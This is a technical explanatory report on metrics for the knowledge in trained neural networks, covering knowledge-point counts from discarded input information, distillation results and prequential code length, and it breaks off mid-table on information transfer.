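# Measuring the knowledge in trained neural networks beyond classification: regression, detection, segmentation and translation

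## What it means to measure the knowledge in a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable values, called weights, to turn an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output such as a label. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs for a set of examples are close to the correct ones. A knowledge metric is a number meant to express how much the network has learned by the end of training. Researchers calculate it from the inputs, the weights, the predictions or the intermediate values inside the network. They designed most existing metrics for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, and tested them mainly on images.

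*Quantifying the knowledge in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), an overview from the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, describes knowledge quantification as an emerging and barely explored topic with few methods. New measures have appeared since, some in 2026, but nobody has settled what "knowledge" should cover. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, call the definition an open problem because it involves cognitive science and neuroscience as well as mathematics.

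### Why accuracy is not a measure of knowledge

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a network gets right. It is easy to compute and is enough for many purposes, but two networks with the same accuracy may have learned quite different things.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed this with BERT, a language model that learns from large amounts of unlabelled text before it is trained for a particular task. They trained 100 copies on MultiNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI examples kept out of training. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs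 ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the copies.

All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they differed only in the random starting values of the final classifier and in the random grouping of the training examples. The copies that did relatively well on sentences of this kind used syntax, while the others came close to treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

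McCoy and colleagues found the difference with another accuracy test, and a better test of that kind is enough, without a new kind of number, when somebody already suspects a particular weakness and can write the test for it. Nobody can write a test for a weakness they haven't thought of, but a measurement taken inside the network might still detect it. There is some reason to hope so, because Juneja and colleagues (2022), according to the same 2023 paper, found that the two groups of BERT copies also differ in their weights, with each group in its own separate region of low error.

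Two networks with equal accuracy can also differ in how much data they need to learn a new task. In *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT. The first was trained only on unlabelled text, and the second was also trained on SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs. After training on 50,000 examples from MultiNLI, they scored 86.0% and 85.8%. After only 1,000 examples, they scored 69.2% and 81.6%, and with no examples, 33.3% and 78.7%. The second version's head start is unsurprising because the SNLI task is very similar, but the scores at 50,000 examples don't show it.

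A third difference is which parts of the input a model relies on. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, over 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. Even when models made identical predictions, those predictions could be attributed to different features (columns of a table, such as age or income). In one experiment, all the models learned from the same split of the data, which rules out chance differences in the training examples as the cause. Most of the evidence comes from tables of data, with a small preliminary test on images. It is an open question whether the finding applies to transformers, the type of network behind BERT.

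### The basic quantities

A network is made up of layers, each of which computes new values from those the previous layer produced. A layer's feature is the vector or map of values it produces for one input. For a photograph of a bird, an early layer's feature might be a map with high values wherever the image has a sharp edge, and a late layer's feature might be a list of a few hundred numbers from which the network computes the label "sparrow".

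The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Networks that predict a number often use the squared error instead, so a prediction of 12 where the correct value is 10 gives a loss of 4.

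Entropy measures uncertainty, also in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

Mutual information is the average number of bits of information that one variable provides about another. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a sparrow, a finch, a car or a truck. Its label $y$ then has an entropy $H(y)$ of 2 bits. A feature $x$ that only distinguishes birds from vehicles leaves two equally likely labels, so the remaining entropy $H(y|x)$ is 1 bit. The mutual information between the feature and the label is the difference, $I(y;x) = H(y) - H(y|x)$, which is 1 bit here.

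Code length connects these quantities. Imagine that Alice has a set of inputs with their labels, Bob has the inputs alone, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that gives each label a probability, there is a code whose total length is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the correct labels:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i|x_i)$$

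Voita and Titov (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that the number of bits needed to encode the labels using a model's predicted probabilities is the usual loss of a classifier. A model that has learned nothing gives all K classes the same probability, so the labels of n examples take $n \log_2 K$ bits, or about 3,322 bits for 1,000 images in ten classes. A model that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 needs about 152 bits for the same images. The average saving per example, compared with a code that uses only the frequencies of the labels, cannot exceed the mutual information between inputs and labels.

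Bob also needs the model, and the 152 bits don't include sending it. In the set-up of *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the design of the network, its starting weights, the training procedure and the unlabelled inputs. Bob can then train the same model as Alice while the labels arrive, so Alice never has to send the weights. This method is called prequential coding. The early labels take many bits to send because the model has seen little data by then, so a model that learns quickly gives a shorter total.

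Voita and Titov show why code length is worth measuring as well as accuracy. They trained a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from a network's features, to predict each word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They compared this with a control task from Hewitt and Liang (2019), which gives every distinct word a random tag, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Judged by accuracy, the features would seem better suited to predicting random tags than real ones. Code length gives the opposite ranking, with 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. One layer higher, the accuracies for the real and random tags were 97.5% and 91.9%, and the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits.

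The last term, knowledge distillation, refers to training a student network to imitate a trained teacher network. For a picture of a sparrow, the teacher might give a probability of 0.70 to "sparrow", 0.25 to "finch" and 0.05 to "truck". The student learns to reproduce all three numbers, whereas ordinary training would supply only the correct label. The student can also imitate the features of the teacher's inner layers. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on this form because imitating the outputs alone passes on very little about how the teacher represents its input.

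Distillation gave researchers a practical reason to measure knowledge. Student networks sometimes outperform networks of the same design that learned directly from the data, and if this is because the teacher passes on knowledge, researchers should be able to measure how much the student gains. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) tried to do this by counting visual concepts in an intermediate layer, and Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended the approach. They mention that engineers also use distillation for object detection and image segmentation, but their experiments cover images, 3D point clouds, sentence sentiment and question answering, all treated as classification.

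### Five forms of output

How well a metric carries over to another task depends a good deal on the form of the target (the correct output for an input). Five forms are relevant here.

- Classification: one class out of K. The network produces K probabilities that add up to one. A photograph gets the label "sparrow", and any other label is wrong.
- Regression: a real number, such as the price of a house or a person's age estimated from a photograph. There is no list of possible answers, and errors come in sizes. An estimate of 41 for a person of 40 is better than an estimate of 60.
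- Object detection: a set of boxes, each with a class. Four numbers give the position and size of a box, and a label gives its content, such as "car" or "pedestrian". The number of boxes changes from image to image, and their order means nothing.
- Segmentation: a class for every pixel. The target is a label map with the height and width of the image, so an image of 500 by 400 pixels has 200,000 labels.
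- Machine translation: a sequence of words. Its length varies, its order matters, and the network usually picks each word in the light of the source sentence and of the words it has already produced.

The definitions in the literature often assume the first form without much discussion, though Voita and Titov state that their labels are whole numbers from 1 to K. The figure of $n \log_2 K$ bits for a model that has learned nothing depends on this assumption, so the formula can't be used for a house price, where there is no K.

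### Three senses of "knowledge"

Papers that claim to measure knowledge do not all measure the same thing. It helps to keep three senses apart.

In the first, knowledge is information about the input that the network keeps. Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe a network as a process that discards information layer by layer. In a photograph of a bird, the late layers have lost most of the information in the background pixels but much less of the information in the pixels of the head and wings. They define knowledge points as the input units that lose clearly less information than the others. The older information bottleneck theory uses the mutual information between the input and a layer's feature. Keeping information is not enough to show learning, because a layer that had learned nothing could keep all of it by passing its input on unchanged. A metric of this kind therefore has to compare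 what the network keeps with what it discards, and someone has to decide which parts of the input should be kept. Zhang and colleagues define knowledge points without human annotation, but they use annotations of the foreground object to judge the quality of those points.

The second sense covers regularities that the network has learned from its training data and that also hold for new data. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) gives one way to measure what the weights contain, which is to take the code length of the training labels for a receiver without the trained weights and subtract the code length for a receiver who has them. Zhang and colleagues (2020) object that this difference mixes patterns with memorised noise, meaning anything that occurs in only one example. They instead measure the difference on new examples and call it information transfer. The word "knowledge"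 still needs some caution. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which also uses code lengths, states that the information a model absorbs means better prediction under a given training procedure, and makes no claim about meaning or the network's internal representations.

Related work looks at the weights alone. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) estimates the algorithmic complexity of the weights, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that could produce them. This complexity falls as a network learns and rises when the network overfits, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. Information transfer, by contrast, grows with the amount of training data until it levels off. When a network is learning well, its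 information transfer is therefore higher and its algorithmic complexity lower, so whether "more information in the weights" means "more knowledge" depends on which quantity is being measured.

Cheng and colleagues' proposal falls somewhere between these two senses. They count interactions, which are groups of input units that affect the output only when all of them are present. For the eye and nose patches of a dog photograph, they take the network's score with both patches visible, subtract the score with only the eye and the score with only the nose, and add the score with neither. If those scores are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, the interaction has a value of 1.5. In their experiments, only about 22 interactions per image had a clear effect for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and about 46 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The score is calculated from the probability of the correct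 class, so the count requires a class label.

The third sense, and the closest to everyday speech, is knowledge as facts that a network can recall. A language model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" has this kind of knowledge, and one could try to count how many such facts it has stored. This can conflict with the second sense. The birthday of a little-known composer may appear in a single training document, and no general pattern predicts it. Memorising it adds to the count of stored facts, but it is noise in a measure of regularities and does not help the network on fresh examples that never mention the composer.

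## Counting knowledge points from discarded input information

The knowledge-point method deals with the first sense of knowledge, the information about the input that a network keeps. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* called the points "visual concepts". Both that paper and the work of Zhang and colleagues take their measure of discarded information from two 2019 papers, one on images and the other on text.

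### Measuring discarded information with noise

If adding strong noise to one patch of a photograph hardly changes a layer's feature, the layer has discarded most of the information in that patch. The layer is still using the patch if even faint noise changes the feature. *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to define an entropy for each input unit, such as a pixel or a small group of pixels.

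Take a trained network, an input $x$ with $n$ units, and the feature $f^* = f(x)$. The weights stay fixed throughout. The method adds Gaussian noise to all the units at once, with a separate standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each:

$$x' = x + \sigma \circ \delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The symbol $\circ$ stands for element-by-element multiplication, so unit $i$ receives random noise of typical size $\sigma_i$. The entropy of the noisy unit is

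$$H_i = \ln \sigma_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e)$$

The second term is always about 1.42, so the entropy depends only on the size of the noise. Doubling that size adds about 0.69 to the entropy.

The aim is to add as much noise as possible while the feature stays close to $f^*$. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that also trains networks, finds the noise sizes that minimise this loss:

$$\text{Loss}(\sigma) = \frac{1}{\delta_f^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(x') - f^* \rVert^2\right] - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i$$

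The first term grows when the noise changes the feature, the second favors higher entropy, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Noise adds entropy with the smallest increase in the first term when it falls on units that the layer barely uses, so these units end up with a large $\sigma_i$. The divisor $\delta_f^2$ is the average squared change in the feature when every unit receives the same small amount of noise. It makes layers with large and small feature values comparable. Ma and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.01 for this noise and adjusted $\alpha$ until the average squared change in the feature was about 1.5 times $\delta_f^2$.

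Zhang and colleagues assume that the prediction never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the feature, so keeping the feature close to the original also keeps the prediction close. They treat all noisy inputs whose features stay close to the original as versions of the same object. The entropy then measures how uncertain the input can become without much change in the network's prediction.

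Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, developed the same measure for text. They started from the mutual information between the input sentences $X$ and a layer's feature $S$. The entropy of the sentences doesn't depend on the network, so the mutual information varies only with the conditional entropy $H(X|S)$, which measures the information the layer discards. They split this quantity into one entropy per sentence and then into one per word. Each word $i$ enters the network as a vector of $K$ numbers, which all receive noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma_i$, so the word's entropy is $K \ln \sigma_i$ plus a constant.

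The split into words assumes that the words of a sentence are independent, but they are not, and neither are neighbouring pixels. A layer may ignore a pixel whose colour can still be inferred from the pixels around it. Ma and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, the entropy of the pixels in an image that a trained decoder rebuilds from the feature. The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. A feature that sums all the pixel values uses every pixel, but no single pixel can be recovered from the sum. The later counts of knowledge points use only the first measure.

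Total entropy is not a score for knowledge. Some of Ma and colleagues' results suggest that discarding less information is better. Residual networks (ResNets), which have shortcut connections around groups of layers, usually discarded more when the researchers damaged them by inserting a block without a shortcut. AlexNets, an early and fairly shallow type of image network, discarded less after distillation than after ordinary training. But deep networks usually discarded more than shallow ones, and Ma and colleagues stress that heavy discarding doesn't mean a network's features are poor, since it may protect the network against noise in the input.

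Which information a layer discards matters more. To measure this, Ma and colleagues calculated what they call concentration, the average entropy of the background pixels minus that of the object's pixels. It is high when the layer keeps information about the object and discards information about its surroundings. Calculating it requires an outline of the object or a box around it.

### From entropies to a count

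Knowledge points turn this contrast between object and background into a count. Let $\Lambda_{bg}$ be the set of background units and $\Lambda_{fg}$ the set of foreground units. The baseline is the average entropy of the background:

$$\overline{H} = \frac{1}{|\Lambda_{bg}|}\sum_{i \in \Lambda_{bg}} H_i$$

A unit is a knowledge point if its entropy is below this average by more than a threshold $b$ ($\overline{H} - H_i > b$). For most of the image networks, $b$ is 0.2. Because the entropy depends on the logarithm of the noise, a knowledge point tolerates less than $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82%, of the noise that a typical background unit tolerates.

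Background units can qualify too, because some of them have a lower entropy than the average of their group. The method counts the two kinds separately:

$$N^{fg}(x) = \sum_{i \in \Lambda_{fg}} \mathbb{1}(\overline{H} - H_i > b), \qquad N^{bg}(x) = \sum_{i \in \Lambda_{bg}} \mathbb{1}(\overline{H} - H_i > b)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The quality of the points is the share that lies on the foreground, averaged over the images:

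$$\lambda = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{N^{fg}(x)}{N^{fg}(x) + N^{bg}(x)}\right]$$

In the image experiments, each unit is normally one cell of a 16 by 16 grid, which gives 256 units per image. All the pixels in a cell share one $\sigma_i$. A network with 44 foreground points and 9 background points on an image has a ratio of 44/53, or 0.83.

### A linear case

The loss has an exact solution when the feature is a single weighted sum of the input units, $f(x) = a \cdot x$. The derivation below is original to this report.

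The noise changes the feature by $\sum_i a_i \sigma_i \delta_i$. Since the $\delta_i$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared change is $\sum_i a_i^2 \sigma_i^2$. Leaving out constants, the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{\delta_f^2}\sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2 - \alpha\sum_i \ln\sigma_i$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_i$ to zero gives $2a_i^2\sigma_i/\delta_f^2 = \alpha/\sigma_i$, and therefore

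$$\sigma_i = \frac{\delta_f\sqrt{\alpha/2}}{|a_i|}, \qquad H_i = \text{constant} - \ln|a_i|$$

The constant is the same for all the units. In $\overline{H} - H_i$ it cancels out, and unit $i$ is a knowledge point when

$$|a_i| > e^{b}\, G_{bg}$$

where $G_{bg}$ is the geometric mean of $|a_j|$ over the background units. With $b = 0.2$, a unit counts if the feature is more than 1.22 times as sensitive to it as to a typical background unit. For a feature with several values, $f(x) = Ax$, the same result holds with the length of the $i$-th column of $A$ in place of $|a_i|$.

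Suppose four background units have sensitivities of 2, 1, 1 and 0.5, and four foreground units have sensitivities of 3, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.2. The geometric mean of the background is 1, so the foreground units with 3 and 1.3 and the background unit with 2 count as knowledge points, which gives a foreground ratio of 2/3. If $b$ rises to 0.5, the threshold becomes 1.65, the unit with 1.3 no longer counts, and the ratio falls to 1/2.

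If even one background unit has no effect on the feature, the geometric mean is zero and the formula counts every unit with any effect as a knowledge point. In practice, gradient descent stops after a limited number of steps, so the noise on such a unit stays finite, but the count may then depend on the number of steps.

We can also use the linear case to estimate the count for a network that has learned nothing. If the $a_i$ are random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, their typical geometric mean is about 0.53 standard deviations. The threshold for $b = 0.2$ is then about 0.65 standard deviations, and about 52% of the units exceed it. The ratio $\lambda$ would be close to the foreground's share of the image. With several thousand random feature values instead of one, the columns of $A$ have nearly equal lengths, so hardly any unit is counted. The count therefore does not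 always start at zero, and a raw count is hard to interpret without the count for an untrained network of the same design.

### Results on photographs of birds

The main comparison is between a distilled student and a baseline network of the same design trained directly on the data. One of the datasets, CUB200-2011, contains photographs of 200 bird species. On this dataset, Zhang and colleagues report that for VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights, the student had an average of 43.77 foreground points and the baseline had 22.50. The student also had fewer background points, 8.73 against 11.27, so $\lambda$ was 0.84 for the student and 0.68 for the baseline. All these figures are for the first of the three fully connected layers at the end of the network.

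The counts depend heavily on the settings, as these results for the same layer of VGG-16 show:

| Grid | Threshold $b$ | Foreground points, student | Foreground points, baseline | $\lambda$, student | $\lambda$, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.20 | 10.06 | 6.47 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.15 | 54.53 | 26.43 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.20 | 43.77 | 22.50 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.25 | 34.73 | 19.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
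| 28 × 28 | 0.20 | 82.70 | 50.77 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The student has a higher count than the baseline in every row, and the same is true for VGG-19, a slightly deeper network. The student's count ranges from 1.6 times the baseline's on the coarsest grid to about twice the baseline's on the middle one. A finer grid raises the count because it has more cells, even when the network is unchanged, so 43.77 is not the number of things the network has learned about a bird.

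The teacher in this comparison had first learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, while the baseline had seen only the birds, so some of the student's lead may have come from ImageNet. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained the teacher from scratch on the birds alone, with artificially varied copies of the images to improve its performance. On the same layer, the teacher then had 34.00 foreground points, the student 29.57 and the baseline 22.50. The student's lead over the baseline shrank from about 21 points to 7, which suggests that most of the larger lead came from ImageNet rather than from distillation as such.

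This second test has several exceptions. On the last fully connected layer, the student had more foreground points than the baseline, 29.78 against 23.26, but a lower $\lambda$, 0.63 against 0.71. On photographs of land mammals from the ILSVRC-2013 dataset, the student had slightly fewer foreground points than the baseline on the first fully connected layer, 35.98 against 36.47. On the second fully connected layer, it had more than its teacher, 42.74 against 38.76, and its $\lambda$ was no better than the baseline's.

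Zhang and colleagues discuss only the case in which the student overtakes the teacher, which they attribute to the teacher's higher average background entropy. But under their formula, a higher background average makes it easier for a unit to count as a knowledge point. The teacher could have a higher background average and a lower count only if its foreground entropies were also higher, which they do not mention.

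*Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* also reports results for ResNets, where the student's lead is much less reliable. On the bird images, the ResNet-152 student had about 0.7 to 1.3 fewer foreground points than the baseline on all three fully connected layers. The ResNet-50 student was about one point ahead on the first layer and slightly behind on the third. These students had the benefit of a teacher trained on ImageNet, so the ordering found for VGG-16 does not hold for distillation in general.

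Another exception comes from a test on ten categories of the MSCOCO image collection. Zhang and colleagues trained four students to imitate only the teacher's ten output values, and all four had fewer foreground points than their baselines. The VGG-11 student had 30.96, compared with 36.20 for its baseline. They had argued that imitating such a small output mainly helps the student concentrate on easy examples. The result fits that account, but the counts don't show directly that this happened.

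Whether more knowledge points correlate with better performance is a separate question. Zhang and colleagues found that $\lambda$ and classification accuracy rise together on the birds, but they compared student networks at different stages of training. Many quantities change in a consistent direction during training, so a comparison between fully trained networks would be stronger evidence.

### Learning speed and detours

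The same counts can be repeated during training to see how quickly a network acquires its foreground points. For each image $x$, Zhang and colleagues find the epoch $\hat{m}_x$ (an epoch is one pass through the training data) at which the network has the most foreground points. They then add up how far the weights have moved by that time, relative to the size of the starting weights $w_0$:

$$d(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{\hat{m}_x}\frac{\lVert w_k - w_{k-1}\rVert}{\lVert w_0\rVert}$$

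$D_{mean}$ and $D_{var}$ are the mean and variance of $d(x)$ over the images. A low $D_{mean}$ means that the network reaches its peak early, and a low $D_{var}$ means that it does so at about the same stage for different images. For VGG-16 on the birds, the student had a $D_{mean}$ of 0.63 and a $D_{var}$ of 0.06, compared with 2.39 and 4.98 for the baseline.

A network can also pick up a point and lose it again, which the authors call a detour. If $S_j(x)$ is the set of foreground points after epoch $j$ and $M$ is the last epoch, the ratio

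$$\rho = \frac{|S_M(x)|}{|\bigcup_{j=1}^{M} S_j(x)|}$$

is the share of all the points ever acquired that remain at the end. In the same experiment, it was 0.66 for the student and 0.50 for the baseline. The authors attribute most failures of these metrics to the shallow design of AlexNet and VGG-11. That can't explain the much deeper ResNet-50, whose student had a $D_{mean}$ of 926.61 on the third fully connected layer, against 111.18 for the baseline.

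### Point clouds, sentiment and question answering

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on 3D point clouds, which describe an object's shape as a set of points in space. The available datasets contained objects without any background, so the researchers gave each object from the ModelNet40 dataset a background of 500 points drawn at random from five objects of other classes. The teacher learned from all the training data, and the student and baseline from a random 10%.

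The student had fewer foreground points than the baseline in three of the eight comparisons, which covered two layers in each of four designs. Two of the three were in DGCNN, where the student had 84.44 points against the baseline's 102.53 on one layer and 54.25 against 119.08 on the other. In PointNet++, the student had 51.15 on the first fully connected layer and the baseline had 16.04. The student's $\lambda$ was lower in only one comparison, so these results support distillation more through the quality of the points than through their number.

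The text experiments used BERT and treated each word as an input unit. One test used SST-2, a set of sentences with positive or negative sentiment. Words that express sentiment were the foreground, and the rest were the background. The student had 1.31 foreground points per sentence, and the baseline had 0.68. The student also had more background points, 1.13 against 0.79, but its $\lambda$ was higher, at 0.53 against 0.39.

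The other test was on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages in which each answer is a stretch of words from the passage. The student had 8.46 foreground points and a $\lambda$ of 0.48, while the baseline had 3.58 points and a $\lambda$ of 0.29. Although the answers are phrases, the task is still classification, because BERT gives every position in the passage a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. In a passage with 300 positions, it chooses twice from 300 classes, one for each position.

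SQuAD also shows that it can be unclear which words in a text count as background. The authors used human judgement to choose the foreground words, which were those related to the answer. With a $\lambda$ of 0.48, about half of the student's points fell on words marked as irrelevant. Some of those points may be mistakes by the network, but others may fall on words that a reader would need to link the question to the right sentence and find the answer.

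### Where the method depends on labels and backgrounds

Calculating the entropy $H_i$ requires a trained network, an input and a choice of layer. The loss contains no class label, and the network doesn't have to be a classifier. Ma and colleagues calculated $H_i$ for auto-encoders, which learn to reproduce their input image and so output a grid of numbers. The values were similar to those of classifiers. The calculation therefore works for another form of output, but the amount of discarded information was little help in identifying which of the two tasks a network had learned.

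Guan and colleagues moved further from classification by studying a network that reads a sequence of the letters a, b, c and d and writes it backwards. It got 81.21% right on test data. In one example, after the network had written c and b, its last hidden layer mainly contained information about those two letters and about a, b and c in the input. The network needs this information to find the next letter, a. The entropies made sense for a task whose output is a sequence, and no one had to mark any part of the input as background.

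Counting knowledge points requires deciding beforehand which units are irrelevant to the task, because the calculation of $\overline{H}$ depends on that choice. The ratio $\lambda$, the two learning-speed metrics and $\rho$ also depend on which units are in the foreground. The mammal photographs had no outlines, so they were cropped around one object and everything inside its box was treated as foreground.

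Zhang and colleagues claim that their method defines knowledge points without human annotation. They have good reasons to avoid annotation, since nobody could label every concept that a network might use, and the labels would reflect the annotators' biases. Their method does not require people to name heads, wings or tails, but they acknowledge that the calculation "requires the annotation of the foreground", which is in tension with their claim. They maintain that this requirement does no harm to the method's generality or its coherence, by which they mean that the results allow fair comparisons between layers and between networks.

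Part of the coherence claim is well supported. Ma and colleagues divided the weights and biases of one layer by 4 and multiplied the weights of the next by 4, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Gradient-based importance maps changed in magnitude, but the entropies stayed the same. In the linear case, this is because dividing every $a_i$ by 4 also divides $\delta_f$ by 4, which leaves each $\sigma_i$ unchanged.

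Comparisons between different networks are harder to justify, because the threshold depends on each network's own background average. In the linear example, the four foreground units have sensitivities of 3, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.2. If the background has a geometric mean of 1, two of them are knowledge points. If a second network uses the foreground in exactly the same way but has a background mean of 2.5, the threshold rises to 3.05 and none of them count. The count therefore measures contrast with the background rather than the amount of information about the object. This may be desirable for birds, since a network that is equally sensitive to the branch has probably learned less about the bird.

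The threshold also varies between networks. It was 0.2 for most image networks and for BERT, 0.25 for AlexNet and most point-cloud networks, and 0.5 for PointNet. In the linear case, these values correspond to sensitivities of 1.22, 1.28 and 1.65 times the background's. A student and a baseline of the same design share a threshold, so comparing them is fair in this respect, but comparing AlexNet with VGG-16 is not because their thresholds differ.

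*Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* limits its results to classification. It says that an extension to object segmentation or video is feasible in theory but that "side information may be required", without specifying what kind. To count knowledge points, that information would have to include a background that everyone can agree is irrelevant. For a network that outputs a number, someone would also have to decide how much the prediction can change before it counts as a different answer.

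## Measuring knowledge as saved code length

Counting knowledge points requires someone to decide which parts of the input are irrelevant. Code length avoids this decision because it depends only on the probabilities that the network assigns to the correct targets. It measures knowledge in the second sense, as learned regularities that hold for new data.

### Sending labels while both sides train

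As described earlier, prequential coding lets Alice send labels to Bob while both train identical copies of a network, starting from the same weights $\theta_0$. Alice encodes the first label with the probabilities that this network gives for the first input. Bob's copy gives the same probabilities, so he can decode the label. Both then train on that example, which gives them the same new weights $\theta_1$, and Alice uses these to encode the second label. After $n$ labels, she has sent

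$$L^{\text{preq}}_{\theta_0}(y_{1:n}|x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i|x_i)$$

bits. The network always predicts a label before training on it, so memorising earlier labels saves nothing unless they help to predict later ones. Training usually includes random steps, so Alice and Bob also have to agree on a seed for their random numbers. Otherwise their networks would drift apart and Bob could no longer decode the labels.

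The exact calculation would require training a new network from scratch for every label, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore send the labels in blocks and retrain only between blocks.

The prequential approach goes back to the statistician A. P. Dawid in 1984. Blier and Ollivier applied it to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, when these networks seemed to have too many weights to compress anything. Sending a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32,000 kilobits, but sending the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without a model takes only 166. With prequential coding, Blier and Ollivier needed 45.3 kilobits for these labels. For the 60,000 MNIST labels, they needed 4.10 kilobits, compared with 199 without a model. Variational coding, an older method that sends the weights with limited precision,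 took 89.0 kilobits for CIFAR-10 and 22.2 for MNIST.

Poor predictions on the first labels increase the total code length. In the best CIFAR-10 run, the code length per label fell below that of guessing after about 1,000 labels, but the running total fell below it only after 5,000. Large networks can overfit the first few examples and then give very low probabilities to the correct labels of the next ones.

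### What to subtract

The total code length includes the bits needed to encode whatever remains unpredictable in the labels, so it does not yet measure what the network has learned. Blier and Ollivier suggested subtracting the code length of the same labels under the final network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* calls this difference the regret.

The regret can overstate what the network has learned, because the final network has already seen these labels. Suppose 1,000 images receive random labels from ten classes. Blier and Ollivier prove that hardly any such set of labels can be compressed by more than a few bits, so Alice has to send about 3,322 bits. A large network can memorise all the labels, which brings its loss on them close to zero. The regret is then also about 3,322 bits, although the network has learned nothing that would help it label another image.

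*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* gives some experimental support for this concern. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), the regret had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new examples than on its training examples. The paper also proves that when the training loss is close to zero, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. The regret is therefore a useful measure of complexity that needs no test data, but a high value can be a sign of memorisation.

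*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* replaces the loss on the training labels with $n$ times the final network's average loss on test examples. In the random-label example, if the network still guesses on new images, each test label takes 3.32 bits to encode, so the difference is zero. The difference can be negative if training has made the network worse on new data.

### Information transfer

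In *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind knowledge points) measure knowledge without using the training labels. They take the algorithmic complexity $K(M)$ of a trained network $M$ and subtract $K(M|D^*)$, its complexity once a set of new examples $D^*$ is known. The difference, $K(M) - K(M|D^*)$, is how much the new examples shorten the description of the network. It excludes chance details memorised from the training data, because new examples don't help to describe them.

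This part is equal, up to small terms, to $K(D^*) - K(D^*|M)$, the amount by which knowing the network shortens the description of the new examples. Nobody can calculate these complexities exactly, so Zhang and colleagues use prequential code lengths in their place. For $k$ new examples, information transfer is

$$L_{IT}^k(M) = L^{\text{preq}}_{\theta_0}(y_{1:k}|x_{1:k}) - L^{\text{preq}}_{M}(y_{1:k}|x_{1:k})$$

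The first term is the code length when Alice and Bob start with the untrained network, and the second is the length when they start with the trained one. In both cases, they continue training as the new labels arrive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the quality of this approximation in theory, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

With $k = 1$, neither network has a chance to train before the only label arrives. The formula becomes

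$$L_{IT}^1(M) = -\log_2 p_{\theta_0}(y_1|x_1) + \log_2 p_M(y_1|x_1)$$

and its average over new examples is the validation loss before training minus the validation loss after it (the validation loss is the average loss on examples kept out of training). If an untrained network guesses among ten classes, each label costs 3.32 bits. If the cost after training is 0.32 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.8 for the correct class, the saving is 3 bits per example.

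For 1,000 new examples, the saving is less than 3,000 bits, because the untrained network learns from the labels too. Suppose its cost per label falls as follows, while the trained network stays at 0.32 bits:

| New labels | Bits per label, untrained start | Bits per label, trained start | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 3.32 | 0.32 | 300 |
| Next 150 | 2.32 | 0.32 | 300 |
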